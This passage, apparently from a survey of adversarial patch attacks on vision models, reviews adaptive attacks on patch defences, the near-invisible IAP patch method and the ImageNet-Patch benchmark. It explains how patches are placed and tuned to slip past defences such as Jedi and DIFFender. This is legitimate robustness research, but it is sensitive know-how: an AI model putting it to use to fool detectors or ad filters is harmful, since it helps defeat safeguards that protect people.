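The patches used for the ranking were white-box attacks on the detectors, but they were not designed to defeat the defences. When Zheng and colleagues tailored attacks to the defences, the order changed. Segment and Complete was easy to bypass, while PAD remained relatively robust. DIFFender, which had ranked last, resisted these attacks better than NutNet, which had ranked first.

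They attribute PAD's resistance partly to its complexity, which makes useful gradients hard to compute, and DIFFender's to the randomness of its image generator. I would treat this as weak evidence of security, because many earlier defences looked strong for the same reasons until someone found a way to attack them without relying on those gradients.

The time needed to compute an attack does offer some protection. DIFFender takes 12 seconds per run, so averaging over 20 random runs at each of 5,000 steps would take nearly two weeks for a single picture. But an attacker needs to compute a universal patch only once, and could rent many processors.

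Zheng and colleagues give a better reason why Jedi and Z-Mask are resistant. Jedi looks for busy texture and Z-Mask for strong activations, and patches seem to need both, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. Byrd Victorica and colleagues provide some evidence against this for Jedi. Their patches designed to evade SpaNN also reduced Jedi's detection rate, by much more than the Jedi paper reported for adaptive attacks. Some of that drop must come from the patches hiding fewer people, because the version of Jedi tested raises an alarm only if removing the suspected patch changes the detector's output.

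### A patch that people can't see

Most patch defences assume that a patch stands out. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested this assumption with patches that are almost invisible. Their method scores each possible position in a picture by dividing the region's importance to the model by how easily a person would notice a change there, then chooses the highest score. A region with an importance of 0.5 and a visibility of 1 scores 0.5, so it would be chosen over one with an importance of 0.8 and a visibility of 4, which scores 0.2. The method then alters the chosen region while keeping each pixel's base colour, and penalises changes where people would notice them.

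The patches covered 14% of the picture. Dutta and Zhang showed pairs of original and altered pictures to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants picked out the altered one 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a simpler method that limited each change to 16 levels.

They then attacked a ResNet-50 classifier behind six defences, counting a success only if the final answer was "toaster":

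| Defence | Brown and colleagues' method | Changes of up to 16 levels | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Segment and Complete | 2.7% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Digital watermarking | 1.4% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

Even the simpler method got past five of the six defences most of the time, so these defences depend heavily on the patch being vivid. Dutta and Zhang computed the patches against the undefended classifier, so patches designed to beat Jedi might do even better against it.

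However, IAP's patches were not universal. It computes a new patch for every picture, because the position and colours depend on what is already there. On one large model this took about 19 seconds per picture. The method would suit an ad network that wants to alter a known ad, but not a publisher who can't read the ads or a person walking past a camera. A pattern that blends into one background would usually stand out against another.

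Dutta and Zhang also made a printed version by a different procedure, starting from a picture of a sticker and training it for several positions. It succeeded in about 70% of 25 photographs, five of each of five objects. Even if the photographs were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 47% to 88%. Because the printed version was made differently and didn't have to force a particular answer, this result doesn't show that the invisible patches work when printed.

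### What a fixed set of patches can show

Computing new patches for every model takes time, so researchers sometimes use ready-made ones. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten universal patches, including the electric guitar patch used to test SpaNN. Each is 50 pixels square and has its own target class. The team computed the patches on three older networks at once, using 20 training pictures and varying the patch's position and angle. They then pasted every patch into the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures and ran 127 models on the resulting 50,000 pictures.

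| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patches | Target class reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, used to make the patches | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet, normally trained | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| A ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |

In the last row, too, the conclusion depends on the measure. The patches almost never made the adversarially trained model predict the target class, but its accuracy still fell by 15.5 percentage points. Pintor and colleagues also tested the models on random patches as a control.

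A fixed set is good for quick comparisons, because everyone tests on the same pictures and can repeat the test after each change to a model. A model that fails against ten old patches is certainly vulnerable. A good score is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the patches may not transfer to a newer network, and an attacker who can read that network would compute better ones. Pintor and colleagues describe the results as approximate and a first step before direct attacks on the model.

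ImageNet-Patch also uses a single patch size, covers ten of the 1,000 possible targets and contains no photographs of printed patches. The patches can't adapt to a defence, and because they are public, a developer can get an excellent score just by training on them.

The data, trained models and attack code that Tramèr and colleagues released are a useful starting point for a common test of perceptual ad-blockers. Co and colleagues reused their imitation of Sentinel, but with different pages and masks, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. A stronger common test would use saved pages from at least 72 unrelated sites, because an attack's success on all of them would support a claim that its success rate is above 95%. It would need both honeypots and masks, and a rule that someone must recompute them against every new defence.
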